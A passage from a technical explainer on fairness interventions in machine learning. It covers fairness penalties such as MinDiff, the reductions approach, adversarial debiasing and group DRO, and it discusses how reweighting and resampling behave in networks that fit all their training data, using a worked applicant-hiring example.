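The numerator in the logarithm is the average predicted probability of outcome y in the applicant's own group, and the denominator is the average over everyone. If the two are equal, the logarithm is zero. For the model that copies the applicant table, the averages for "hired" are 0.6 and 0.2 in the two groups and 0.44 overall, and the penalty is 0.082 per applicant. Since only averages enter the logarithm, the prejudice remover also misses the disparity in the example with equal averages. It needs A both in training and at prediction, because Kamishima and colleagues fit a separate set of weights for each group. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George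 and colleagues build on the same idea to handle more than two classes and combinations of attributes, such as sex and race together.

A more demanding penalty compares the whole distribution of scores. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, introduced one under the name MinDiff. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is calculated from pairs of people. If s₁, …, s_m are the scores in group 0 and t₁, …, t_n are the scores in group 1, then

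$$\mathrm{MMD}=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,s_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(t_i,t_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,t_j),\qquad k(s,t)=e^{-(s-t)^2/l^2}$$

The function k is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, the terms cancel. In the example with equal averages and l = 0.1, the terms are 0.50, 0.625 and 0.26, so the MMD is about 0.86 and the penalty detects the disparity.

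Restricting the calculation to people with Y = 1 targets true positive rates, and restricting it to people with Y = 0 targets false positive rates. For more than two groups, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) compares each group's scores with the overall distribution. MinDiff needs A for only part of the training data and doesn't need it at prediction time.

Prost and colleagues tested the MMD penalty on the Adult dataset with a small network. Without any penalty, the network was 84.5% accurate and had a gap of 0.12 between the sexes' false positive rates. An older penalty, based on the correlation between score and group, could not bring the gap below 0.02, and at that point accuracy had dropped to about 65%. MMD brought the gap under 0.01 and kept accuracy above 83%. They also tested both penalties on a large production classifier that flags undesirable items. MMD reduced the protected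 group's false positive rate from 5.2 times the majority's, the ratio with the correlation penalty, to 2.8 times, with no loss on the main task, though this is still a large disparity.

### When the penalty switches itself off

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, found the weakness that the applicant table suggests. They trained networks of different widths to recognize blond hair in the CelebA photographs, with a MinDiff penalty on the difference between blond men's and blond women's scores. In a narrow network, which could not memorize the training set, the penalty cut the gap in true positive rates from 48.8 to 37.1 points. In the widest network, it barely reduced the gap, from 42.5 to 41.6 points.

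After about 20,000 training steps, the larger networks classified every training photograph correctly. The gap on the training data was then zero, so the penalty was zero too, although the gap on new photographs was still above 40 points. Veldanda and colleagues expect the same result for any penalty that depends on errors. A penalty for demographic parity is different, because a model that reproduces unequal labels still has unequal rates of positive predictions.

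The remedy is to prevent the network from fitting the training data perfectly. One option is early stopping, which ends training before the loss reaches its minimum. Another is flooding, which replaces the loss L with

$$L' = |L-b|+b$$

When L falls below the chosen level b, the sign inside the bars flips and training pushes the loss back up. The penalty then always has some errors to work on. To compare the results, Veldanda and colleagues adjusted the cutoffs for men and women after training until the gap was at most 10 points, and measured the error that remained:

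| Widest network on CelebA | Error with gap of at most 10 points |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.8% |
| MinDiff | 6.1% |
| MinDiff with early stopping | 4.7% |
| MinDiff with flooding | 4.7% |

MinDiff alone did not help, but combining it with early stopping or flooding reduced the error by about a fifth compared with training without the MinDiff penalty. The table has no entry for early stopping or flooding without MinDiff, so it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the penalty. Flooding also did little on a second dataset, where early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) worked better.

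### Setting a limit on the gap

With a penalty, the employer picks λ and finds out afterwards what gap it produces. With a constraint, the employer states the largest acceptable gap and asks for the most accurate model within it. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to do this with almost any learning algorithm. For demographic parity with no gap allowed, their method looks for the best solution to

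$$\min_{h}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \mathrm{err}(h)+\sum_{a}\lambda_a\Bigl[P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)-P(\hat Y=1)\Bigr]$$

This expression is called a Lagrangian, and Agarwal and colleagues treat it as a game between two players. One player chooses the model h to minimize it, and the other chooses the multipliers λ_a to maximize it, subject to a cap B on their total size. Each multiplier sets a penalty. If group 0's rate is above average, a positive λ₀ penalizes the model for recommending its members.

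The first round on the applicant table starts with all prices at zero, so the learner returns the model that copies the labels. The overall rate is 44%. Group 0 is 16 points above it and group 1 is 24 points below it. The method adds these violations, times a learning rate, to a running total θ_a for each group, and then sets the prices to

$$\lambda_a = B\,\frac{e^{\theta_a}-e^{-\theta_a}}{1+\sum_{a'}\bigl(e^{\theta_{a'}}+e^{-\theta_{a'}}\bigr)}$$

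With a learning rate of 1 and B = 6, the totals are 0.16 and −0.24 and the multipliers λ are 0.38 and −0.57. To train the learner, we convert these multipliers into a penalty for each applicant. Recommending someone from group a adds a penalty of λ_a/p_a − Σλ, where p_a is the group's share of the applicants. The penalty is 0.82 in group 0 and −1.24 in group 1, so the learner is discouraged from recommending applicants in group 0 and encouraged to recommend those in group 1.

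In the second round, the learner minimizes the total penalty, counting each mistake as 1. Recommending a rejected member of group 1 is a mistake, but the discount lowers its penalty to −0.24, below the zero penalty for correctly rejecting that person. The new model therefore recommends all 400 members of group 1. Recommending someone hired from group 0 carries a penalty of 0.82, still less than the penalty of 1 for wrongly rejecting them, so group 0's rate stays at 60%. The gap is again 40 points, but it now favors group 1.

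The overshoot is harmless, because the method's output is the average of the models from all rounds. If the employer tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which of the two models to use, both groups have a rate of 60%. The expected error rate is 16%, the lowest possible at parity. Real problems are less tidy and take more rounds. The method stops when neither player could gain more than a preset amount by changing its choice. (Since the costs act as weights on the examples, one can also read the whole procedure as a form of reweighting.)

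The method needs A in training but not at prediction. Its predictions are partly random, so two applicants with identical records can get different answers, which an employer may find hard to defend. Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer a grid search, which trains one model for each of many fixed penalty weights and picks the best. The grid search is practical only with few groups. Demographic parity requires searching one dimension with two groups and three with four groups, while equalized odds with four groups requires six. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on debiasing software, warns that in the AIF360 version of the grid search, the gap between two groups can be twice the limit that the user sets. This is because the limit applies to each group's distance from the average, and one group can be above the average while the other is below.

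Agarwal and colleagues compared the randomized version with reweighting, relabelling and post-processing on four datasets, using logistic regression and decision trees. The randomized version matched or beat all three in almost every comparison. Reweighting gave accurate models but often left a substantial gap between groups, while post-processing removed the gap but sometimes led to more errors.

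The constraint applies to the training data and holds only approximately for new applicants. How closely it holds depends on the size of the smallest cell used to compute it. In the applicant table, an equal opportunity constraint uses the 80 hired members of group 1. A true positive rate of 50% measured on 80 people has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, so a one-point limit on the gap between groups would mean little. A network that memorizes its training data can also satisfy an equal opportunity constraint trivially, for the same reason that MinDiff failed in wide networks.

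Zhang, Li and colleagues extend the reductions approach to problems with many classes, and their analysis makes clear how a model without access to A can satisfy a constraint on A. For demographic parity, the optimal model gives each class the score

$$P(Y=y\mid x)+\sum_a \lambda_{y,a}\left(1-\frac{P(A=a\mid x)}{P(A=a)}\right)$$

and picks the class with the highest score. Group 1 makes up 40% of the applicants. Suppose its multiplier for "hired" is −0.1 and the others are zero. An applicant whose features suggest an 80% chance of belonging to group 1 gets a bonus of 0.1, one with a 40% chance gets nothing, and one who clearly belongs to group 0 loses 0.1. The correction works through proxies, as it does with reweighting, so a member of group 1 with an untypical record may be worse off for it.

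### Training against a second network

Adversarial training replaces the formula for disparity with a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict A from the main model's output. If the adversary succeeds, the output contains information about the group, and training adjusts the main model to make the adversary fail. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, choose the adversary's input to suit the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, the adversary receives the prediction, and for equalized odds it receives the prediction and the true label. For equal opportunity, it receives the prediction, but only for examples with Y = 1.

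In the applicant table, an adversary with no information does best by always guessing group 0, which is right for 600 of the 1,000 applicants. If it is given the copying model's predictions, it can guess group 0 for everyone recommended and group 1 for everyone rejected, which is right for 680. At parity, the predictions no longer help, and its best score returns to 600. For equalized odds, the adversary already has the labels, so a perfect copy of them gives it no new information and it does not penalize the copying model.

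Each training step has two parts. The adversary adjusts its own parameters to lower its loss L_A. The main model, with prediction loss L_P and parameters W, then moves against the direction

$$\nabla_W L_P-\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P-\alpha\,\nabla_W L_A$$

The first term is the ordinary training gradient. The second removes the component of that gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that improving the model's predictions doesn't also lower the adversary's loss. The third raises the adversary's loss, and α sets how strongly. With two parameters and gradients (1, 1) for the model and (1, 0) for the adversary, the sum is (−α, 1), so the model steps in the direction (α, −1). The adversary's loss rises in proportion to α, and the prediction loss changes in proportion to α − 1, so if α is above 1, the model loses accuracy as the group becomes harder to detect.

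The method needs A only during training. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell prove that it reaches the chosen criterion if both networks converge and the adversary is strong enough, but they concede that neural networks do not usually meet the proof's assumptions. In their experiments, training diverged quickly when the settings were wrong. It also got stuck in poor solutions, often closer to demographic parity than to the equalized odds they wanted. They got it to work by raising α gradually and shrinking the step size.

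Their results on Adult look good in summary. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the sexes ended up with nearly the same true and false positive rates. The counts behind those rates are less encouraging:

| People in the test set | Ordinary training | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Women with high incomes, correctly identified | 325 of 590 | 327 of 590 |
| Other women, wrongly predicted to have high incomes | 120 of 4,831 | 313 of 4,831 |
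| Men with high incomes, correctly identified | 2,062 of 3,256 | 1,840 of 3,256 |
| Other men, wrongly predicted to have high incomes | 697 of 7,604 | 533 of 7,604 |

The gap in true positive rates closed because the model missed 222 more men while finding only two more women, which is an example of levelling down. Women received 195 more positive predictions, but 193 of those were wrong. If a positive prediction meant a loan, more women would get loans, but almost all of the additional loans would go to women who didn't qualify.

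In many later versions, the adversary takes the network's internal representation as input rather than its final prediction. This can remove information that the task needs. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, give the example of a loan applicant who has worked as a nurse. The occupation suggests that the applicant is a woman, but it is also relevant to whether she can repay.

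Wang and colleagues tested the effect on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with colour as the protected attribute. In the training set, 95% of the pictures were in colour for five of the kinds, and 95% were in grey for the other five. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 88.5% on a balanced test set. Two versions of adversarial training gave about 84%, because the network became worse at distinguishing the objects as well as the colours. Adversarial training didn't hide the attribute very well either, since a new classifier trained on the resulting representation could still tell colour from grey 78% of the time, compared with 99% after ordinary training. Even if the adversary fails to detect an attribute during training, another classifier may still be able to.

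These difficulties persist in current work. Ekanayake and colleagues combine an adversary on the representation with a penalty for demographic parity on the predictions, which gives three losses to balance. They report that naive choices of weights made training unstable, so they search for the weights automatically. Others use several adversaries at once, and Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) include such variants in *fairlib*, a software toolkit for comparing fairness methods. The added computing time varies widely. Han and colleagues found that training with one adversary took 36 times as long as ordinary training on a set of tweets, but only 1.3 times as long on a set of biographies.

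### Concentrating on the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) drops the average loss altogether and minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

The groups are usually combinations of attribute and label, such as the hired members of group 1. Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training erratic, so the algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced keeps a weight q_g for each group and shifts it gradually. In simplified form, each step does

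$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}\,e^{\eta L_{g'}(\theta)}}$$

and then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss, the sum of q_g L_g over the groups.

Suppose training starts from the blanket model, which rejects everyone in group 1 and is right about group 0. If the loss counts mistakes, it is 1 for the hired members of group 1 and 0 for the other three groups. With equal starting weights and η = 1, their weight rises from 25% to 48% after one step, and to 71% after the next if the model hasn't improved. In ordinary training, these 80 people would make up 8% of the weight. Once the model does better on them, another group may have the highest loss, and the weight shifts to that group.

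An advantage of group DRO over penalties on a gap is that it never rewards making the model worse for the better-off group for its own sake, because that doesn't lower the highest loss. But it doesn't prevent this either, since the loss of any group below the maximum can rise to that maximum without changing the objective. Group DRO also doesn't require equal losses, and the remaining gap can be large if one group is harder to predict. Biased or random label errors are a particular danger, because a group whose labels are partly noise will keep a high loss whatever the model does, and so will attract weight that could have helped another group.

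Group DRO needs A for the training examples but not at prediction. Like MinDiff, it fails if the network memorizes the training set, because every group's loss is then close to zero and there is no worst-off group to favour. On CelebA, group DRO with the usual settings had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty on large parameters 1,000 times stronger than the default, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.5%. With early stopping instead, worst-group accuracy reached 88.3%. Under ordinary training, a network that can't fit every example makes its errors in the smallest group, so the same changes lowered worst-group accuracy, to 37.8% with the stronger penalty and 25.0% with early stopping.

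Even a regularized network does worse on new examples than on training examples, and the gap is largest for small groups. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new examples in the smallest group and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C = 1, the 80 hired members of group 1 would get an extra 0.11 and the 360 hired members of group 0 an extra 0.05, which would push training toward a lower loss in the smaller group.

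### Giving each group its own part of the model

The architecture can also treat groups separately. Training a separate model for each group would leave group 1 with only 400 records, so the usual designs share most of the network. In the version Wang and colleagues tested, a shared encoder turns the input into a representation, and each group has its own head, the final layer that makes the prediction. The encoder is trained on all the records, and each head only on its own group's. Everyone in a group has the same membership, so it can't help that group's head predict the label.

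The employer can use the heads in two ways. If A is known for a new applicant, that group's head makes the decision. In the applicant table this does nothing for demographic parity, because the head for group 0 learns from data with a hiring rate of 60% and the head for group 1 from data with a rate of 20%. If A is unknown, or the employer doesn't want to use it, one can add up the scores of all the heads:

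$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\ \sum_{a}s_a(y,x)$$

Here s_a(y, x) is the score that group a's head gives to label y. The same rule then applies to everyone, and the method needs A only in training. In Wang and colleagues' test, summing the heads' scores worked better than every other method they tried.

Han and colleagues separate the groups earlier in the network. Their gated model has one shared encoder E and a further encoder E_a for each group, and a gate selects the encoder that matches the person:

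$$\hat y = C\bigl(E(x),\ \textstyle\sum_a g_a E_a(x)\bigr)$$

where g_a is 1 for the person's own group and 0 for the others, and C is a classifier that reads both representations. The idea came from text, where groups may use the same words differently. A model that ignores this can make more mistakes about one group even after the training data have been balanced.

The gated model needs A in training and at prediction. Where A is missing for new people, Han and colleagues replace the gate's values with ones that favour no group. The gate gives the model more information about groups but doesn't by itself make it fair. Used alone, it widened the gap on both of their datasets, and they recommend combining it with balanced training data. Separate components also have little data to learn from when a group is small. In the applicant table, the encoder for group 1 would have only 80 people from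 which to learn the characteristics of successful applicants.

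## Where the line between the two kinds blurs

Weighting an applicant's record can be seen as changing the data, by adding copies of the record, or as changing the loss, by multiplying that record's contribution to it. Other methods create new examples and a new loss together, or change the data during training. Researchers have divided the field in several ways, and the divisions are least clear for these methods.

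### Published divisions

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) made an early version of this distinction in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They sorted existing research into methods that modify the classifier, such as the regularizer of Kamishima and colleagues, and methods that modify the data. The second group included their own method for repairing features, relabelling, and Calders and colleagues' method for reweighting records. They had no separate class for post-processing.

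Debiasing methods are usually divided into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, according to the stage at which they act. In *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) argue that this division neglects the common case of adapting a large trained network, because pre-processing and in-processing would require training again from scratch and post-processing doesn't use the network's parameters. They add a class called intra-processing, for methods that take a dataset and a trained model and return a model with new parameters. Their simplest example repeatedly multiplies every parameter by a random number close to 1 and keeps the most accurate version whose gap stays below a set limit. Another uses an adversary, much as in-processing methods do, but on a trained model, so the same technique can belong to either class depending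 on whether the network has already learned the task.

Parraga and colleagues surveyed 95 methods for images and text and also found the usual classes too coarse. Their distributional class contains methods that modify the dataset before training. They divide training methods into one-step training, which produces a fair model in a single optimization, and two-step training, which repairs an existing biased model. Their inferential class covers methods that need no further training. Besides adjusting thresholds, these include choosing prompts for a language model and altering the vectors that represent words.

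| Method | Feldman and colleagues | Usual division | Savani and colleagues | Parraga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Data | Pre-processing | Pre-processing | Distributional |
| Fairness regularizer | Classifier | In-processing | In-processing | One-step training |
| Adversarial training of a finished model | Classifier | No clear place | Intra-processing | Two-step training |
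| Group-specific thresholds | No clear place | Post-processing | Post-processing | Inferential |

The divisions are mostly alike in how they classify changes to the data, but they differ in how they classify changes to the model. None gives a firm rule for methods that change both, and Parraga and colleagues accept that a method can belong to several of their classes.

### Handing over the data file

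A test helps with the hard cases. Suppose the employer applies a method, saves the resulting data file, and gives it to someone who trains a model in the ordinary way, with the usual loss and equal weight on every row. The method is distributional if its effect on fairness remains, and algorithmic if the effect disappears.

Resampling and relabelling pass the test easily. Fixed loss weights also pass if the employer converts them into repeated rows. If the weights stay in a separate column, a recipient who ignores it trains on the original data. Kamiran and Calders's weights for the four cells of the applicant table are 11/15, 7/5, 11/5 and 7/10, and multiplying them by 30 gives 22, 42, 66 and 21. A file with that many copies of each record has 30,000 rows, of which 5,280, or 17.6%, are hired members of group 1, exactly as the weights require. The same conversion works, at least approximately,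 for any fixed set of weights, so fixed weights are distributional.

Feldman and colleagues wanted a stronger guarantee that holds whatever learning algorithm the recipient uses. They start from the 80% rule, a US guideline under which a model has disparate impact if it selects group 1 at less than 80% of the rate for group 0. If a model breaks this rule, its decisions can be used to predict group membership better than chance, by guessing that everyone it selects is in group 0 and everyone it rejects is in group 1. They measure these guesses by the average of the two groups' error rates, which is 50% for chance. This average is 30% for the copying model, which selects 60% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, and at most 47.5% for any model that selects 20% of group 1 and breaks the rule. So if nobody can predict the group from the features with an average error of 47.5% or less, no model trained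 on those features can select 20% of group 1 and break the rule. The requirement gets stricter as the selection rate falls. If a model selects 2% of group 1, the limit is 49.75%, which is very hard to tell from chance.

The test is harder to apply when the data change during training. Neural networks usually learn from small random batches of examples, and *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) adjusts how often each group appears in them. For equal opportunity, the algorithm compares the losses on the two groups' positive examples after each pass through the data, then shifts a fixed amount of sampling probability towards the group with the higher loss. In the applicant table, 36% of the examples drawn would normally be hired members of group 0 and 8% hired members of group 1. If the model keeps doing worse on group 1 and each shift is one percentage point, both shares reach 22% after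 14 passes, and they keep moving if the gap remains.

On Compas, ordinary logistic regression had an equal opportunity gap of 0.239, measured as the largest distance between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate. Kamiran and Calders's fixed weights reduced it to 0.137, and FairBatch reduced it to 0.022, with almost the same accuracy in all three cases. On Adult, the fixed weights increased the gap from 0.054 to 0.134, while FairBatch reduced it to 0.011. The fixed weights are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they were designed for demographic parity. But when Roh and colleagues measured demographic parity on Adult, FairBatch still had the smaller gap, 0.010 compared with 0.052, though its accuracy was 1.2 points lower.

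FairBatch's sampling depends on the model's current mistakes, so a data file can't reproduce the procedure, though it can reproduce the result. Roh and colleagues prove that, for equal opportunity and under certain conditions, the sampling rates converge to the ones that minimize the gap. The search is algorithmic, but it finds a data distribution, which the employer could build into a file by duplicating examples to match those rates. A recipient who trained the same kind of model on that file would get much the same result, but one who trained a different kind couldn't expect the same gap.

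Roh and colleagues' labels depend heavily on timing. They class a rival method as pre-processing even though it finds its weights by training an entire model repeatedly. FairBatch does its search within a single training run. On synthetic data, it took 450 passes to reduce the demographic parity gap to 0.040, while the rival took 16,000 to reach 0.042.

Zemel and colleagues' method, learned fair representations, replaces the records with new features that preserve information about the label while making the groups more alike. Roh and colleagues classify this as pre-processing, and it passes the test if the employer hands over the new features. But the recipient also needs the encoder that produced them, because each new applicant's record must go through it. If the employer trains the encoder and classifier together, as in adversarial training on an internal representation, there is no finished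 file to hand over, so the method is algorithmic even if its objective is identical.

Counterfactual pairs with a consistency loss are a true mixture. Let x′ be a copy of record x with the protected attribute and its proxies swapped. Training then minimizes

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\ell(f(x'),y)+\mu\,\bigl(f(x)-f(x')\bigr)^2$$

where μ sets how strongly the model must treat the two versions alike. If the recipient gets both versions as separate rows, the first two terms survive and the third does not. The employer can measure how much each part contributes by also training with μ = 0.

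Parraga and colleagues class counterfactual examples as one-step training, although ordinary training on a saved file of them would keep part of the effect. They also count a method from Chen and Joo as distributional, even though it relies on a change to the training loss. Annotators tend to label women's faces as happy more often than men's, so Chen and Joo measure facial expressions objectively and add a loss that makes the network treat similar expressions alike, whatever the person's sex. They don't change the labels, so ordinary training on their data would reproduce the annotators' bias.

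### Why weighting and resampling should be equivalent

Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution that the employer would like to have. If every example has the weight w = Q/P, the average weighted loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]=\sum_z P(z)\,\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\,\ell(z)=\sum_z Q(z)\,\ell(z)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$$

where z runs over all possible examples. This is the expected loss on data drawn from Q, which is what resampling provides. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the same derivation for the case where only the distribution of the features changes. The identity holds only if P is positive wherever Q is.

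Resampling and weighting can give different results even when their expected losses are equal, because training usually follows noisy estimates of the loss from small batches. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show that weighting can make these estimates much noisier. If a group has a share f of the sample and should have a share a, its contribution to the noise includes its average squared gradient multiplied by a under resampling and by a²/f under weighting. The second factor is a/f times the first, and a/f is the weight given to the group.

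Their first example has a single parameter θ and two groups. Group 1's examples pull θ towards −1 when it is negative, and group 2's pull it towards 1 when it is positive. Group 2 is 60% of the population, so θ = 1 is the better solution, but it is only 10% of the sample, so weighting gives each of its examples a weight of 6. The learning rate is 0.5. With resampling, every draw from group 2 halves the distance between θ and 1. With weighting, draws from group 2 are rarer and each step is six times as long, so θ overshoots 1 and ends up twice as far away on the other side. Starting from 1.1, five draws from group 2 take θ to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2, where group 2's examples no longer affect it.

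An and colleagues' stability conditions imply that the largest safe learning rate near θ = 1 is 2 with resampling and 1/3 (2 divided by the weight) with weighting. A smaller learning rate would solve the problem in this example. In a second example, with differently shaped losses, weighting still ended in the worse solution at a learning rate of 0.12. The weights in the applicant table are at most 2.2, so this kind of instability would be a smaller concern there.

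### Networks that fit every training example

A more serious problem is that weighting can lose its effect in networks large enough to classify all their training data correctly. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and 17 weightings that ranged from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect on that number.

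The differently weighted networks also agreed about individual images, with an average of 82% giving a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starting points. The 82% figure comes from majority votes over nine networks per weighting, which removes some randomness, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference, because the network could still memorize them.

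Discarding data had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training data, the trained network assigned more images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear model that already classifies every training example correctly. Let m be an example's margin, meaning how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary, and let c be the overall size of the model's parameters. With cross-entropy loss, an example of weight w contributes approximately

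$$w\,e^{-cm}=e^{-c\left(m-\frac{\ln w}{c}\right)}$$

Training can always reduce this by increasing c, so c keeps growing. The right-hand side shows that a weight has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by (ln w)/c. For a weight of 2.2, the shift is 0.079 when c is 10 and 0.00079 when c is 1,000. In the limit, only the positions of the examples matter, and the boundary ends up where the smallest margin is as large as possible.

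*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) explains the same result without the formula. Giving an example a whole-number weight is the same as repeating it, and repeating an example doesn't move the boundary with the largest margin. So the employer's file of 30,000 rows would do no better than the weights, because it contains the same 1,000 examples as before.

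*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that the weights affect how fast a linear model approaches this limit but not the limit itself. Its bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t training steps, so halving the bound reached at 1,000 steps takes 1,000,000 steps. Weights can therefore matter at ordinary training lengths even if their effect eventually vanishes. Byrd and Lipton found that, under the most extreme weights, a language model usually fine-tuned for three or four passes needed more than 100 before its predictions settled. Xu and colleagues also show that the weights change the final solution if no linear boundary separates the data.

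### Why discarding examples still works

Discarding examples can move the decision boundary by removing the points that determine it. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) shows that this effect depends on the tails of the data, meaning how far the most extreme examples lie from the average.

Suppose a single score separates two classes, and the scores in each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The larger class has 10,000 examples with an average score of −4, and the smaller has 100 with an average of 4. A boundary at 0 minimizes the error rate of whichever class fares worse. But the highest of 10,000 scores is typically about 3.85 above the class average, while the lowest of 100 is about 2.5 below it. The closest points of the two classes are then near −0.15 and 1.5, and the boundary halfway between them is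 at about 0.67. That boundary misclassifies roughly one new member of the smaller class in 2,300, compared with one in 32,000 for a boundary at 0. Discarding 9,900 examples of the larger class typically moves the halfway boundary back to about 0, because the extremes are symmetrical again. Copying each example of the smaller class 100 times doesn't move the boundary, because the lowest score stays the same.

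If the scores have sharp upper and lower limits, as in a uniform distribution, both classes reach nearly to those limits whatever their size, so discarding data doesn't help. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for imbalanced groups within balanced classes, where the imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it.

### Making the weights matter again

Since the shift is (ln w)/c, one remedy is to stop c from growing. A penalty on large parameters does this directly, and early stopping ends training while c is still small. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on squared parameters restored some of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not, probably because it doesn't limit the size of the parameters. Byrd and Lipton object that the penalty is an odd way to control the correction. The effect of a weight of 2.2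 then depends on a penalty that the employer may have chosen for other reasons.

Wang and colleagues blame the loss function instead. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows, and they replace it with a loss that falls more slowly. For large margins, an example then contributes approximately

$$\frac{w}{(cm)^{\alpha}}=\frac{1}{c^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{w}{m^{\alpha}}$$

where α > 0 is a setting. The factor 1/c^α is the same for every example, so the relative importance of the weights no longer changes as c grows. With α = 1, a weight of 2.2 is equivalent to dividing an example's margin by 2.2, however long training continues.

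In their theoretical setting, which has many more features than examples, the right weight is the cube of the imbalance. If one class is ten times as common as the other, the rare class needs a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. When the imbalance is severe enough, the boundary with the largest margin has an error rate of at least 1/8, while the new loss with weighting can bring the error close to zero.

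Their experiments with networks used smaller powers. They trained on 3,255 CelebA photographs, with only 33 in the smallest combination of hair colour and sex, and on images of cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance. Weights had little effect with cross-entropy, but the new loss with weights improved test accuracy by up to 9%. Early stopping helped both losses, and ordinary cross-entropy on a subsampled dataset also performed competitively. The new loss is an algorithmic change by the data-file test, but its purpose is to make a distributional correction work.

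Recent evidence does not favour subsampling in general. As *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) recounts, Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that subsampling gave low error on minority groups in very large models while upweighting the minority failed, but later work found both methods competitive on common benchmarks. Better tuning of regularization and early stopping may explain part of the difference.

Weighting can even be the better choice when the model cannot fit all its data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study the case where one retrains only the last layer of a network. They derive the weight on the smaller class that gives both classes the same error:

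$$\rho=r+(r-1)\,\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

Here π is the smaller class's share of the data, r is the number of majority examples per minority example, and δ is the number of dimensions per training example. In their synthetic example, π and δ are both 0.2, so r is 4 but the best weight is 7. According to their formulas, that weight gives an error of 5.5% in both classes, while discarding majority examples gives 9.1%. Both methods equalize the errors, but discarding leaves only 40% of the data, which raises δ from 0.2 to 0.5.

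As the amount of data grows, δ approaches zero, the best weight returns to r and the two methods coincide. If δ is larger than 2π, no finite weight can equalize the errors. The derivation assumes normally distributed data and a squared loss, but Stromberg and colleagues also found that smaller samples of photographs needed larger weights.

Two other recent results suggest that exact balance is often the wrong target for large networks. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) varies an exponent that strengthens the sampling weights of minority groups, where a value of 1 gives the original scheme. Worst-group accuracy was highest at about 1.8 on a dataset of bird photographs and 1.2 on CelebA, and much larger values made training unstable. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a weight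 for each example, and the best weights did not give the groups equal totals. These weights improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.0 point over a leading method that retrains the last layer on balanced data.

### A constraint as a series of data files

The line also blurs from the algorithmic side. Each round of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach is an ordinary weighted problem. For every applicant, one can add up the round's penalties and the cost of a mistake, and compare the totals for recommending and rejecting. The cheaper decision becomes the label, and the difference in cost becomes the weight. In the second round on the applicant table, this gives:

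| Cell | Cost of recommending | Cost of rejecting | New label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, hired | 0.82 | 1 | Hire | 0.18 |
| Group 0, rejected | 1.82 | 0 | Reject | 1.82 |
| Group 1, hired | −1.24 | 1 | Hire | 2.24 |
| Group 1, rejected | −0.24 | 0 | Hire | 0.24 |

A constraint on the model has become a data file with new weights and 320 changed labels. Ordinary training on this file would produce the second round's model. But the final product averages the models from all the rounds, and the employer can't write the later files until it has seen the earlier models' mistakes. The method is therefore an algorithmic loop around distributional rounds. Roh and colleagues describe FairBatch in similar terms, as an outer search for sampling rates around an inner problem of ordinary training. Group DRO also shifts weight between groups in response to the model's losses.

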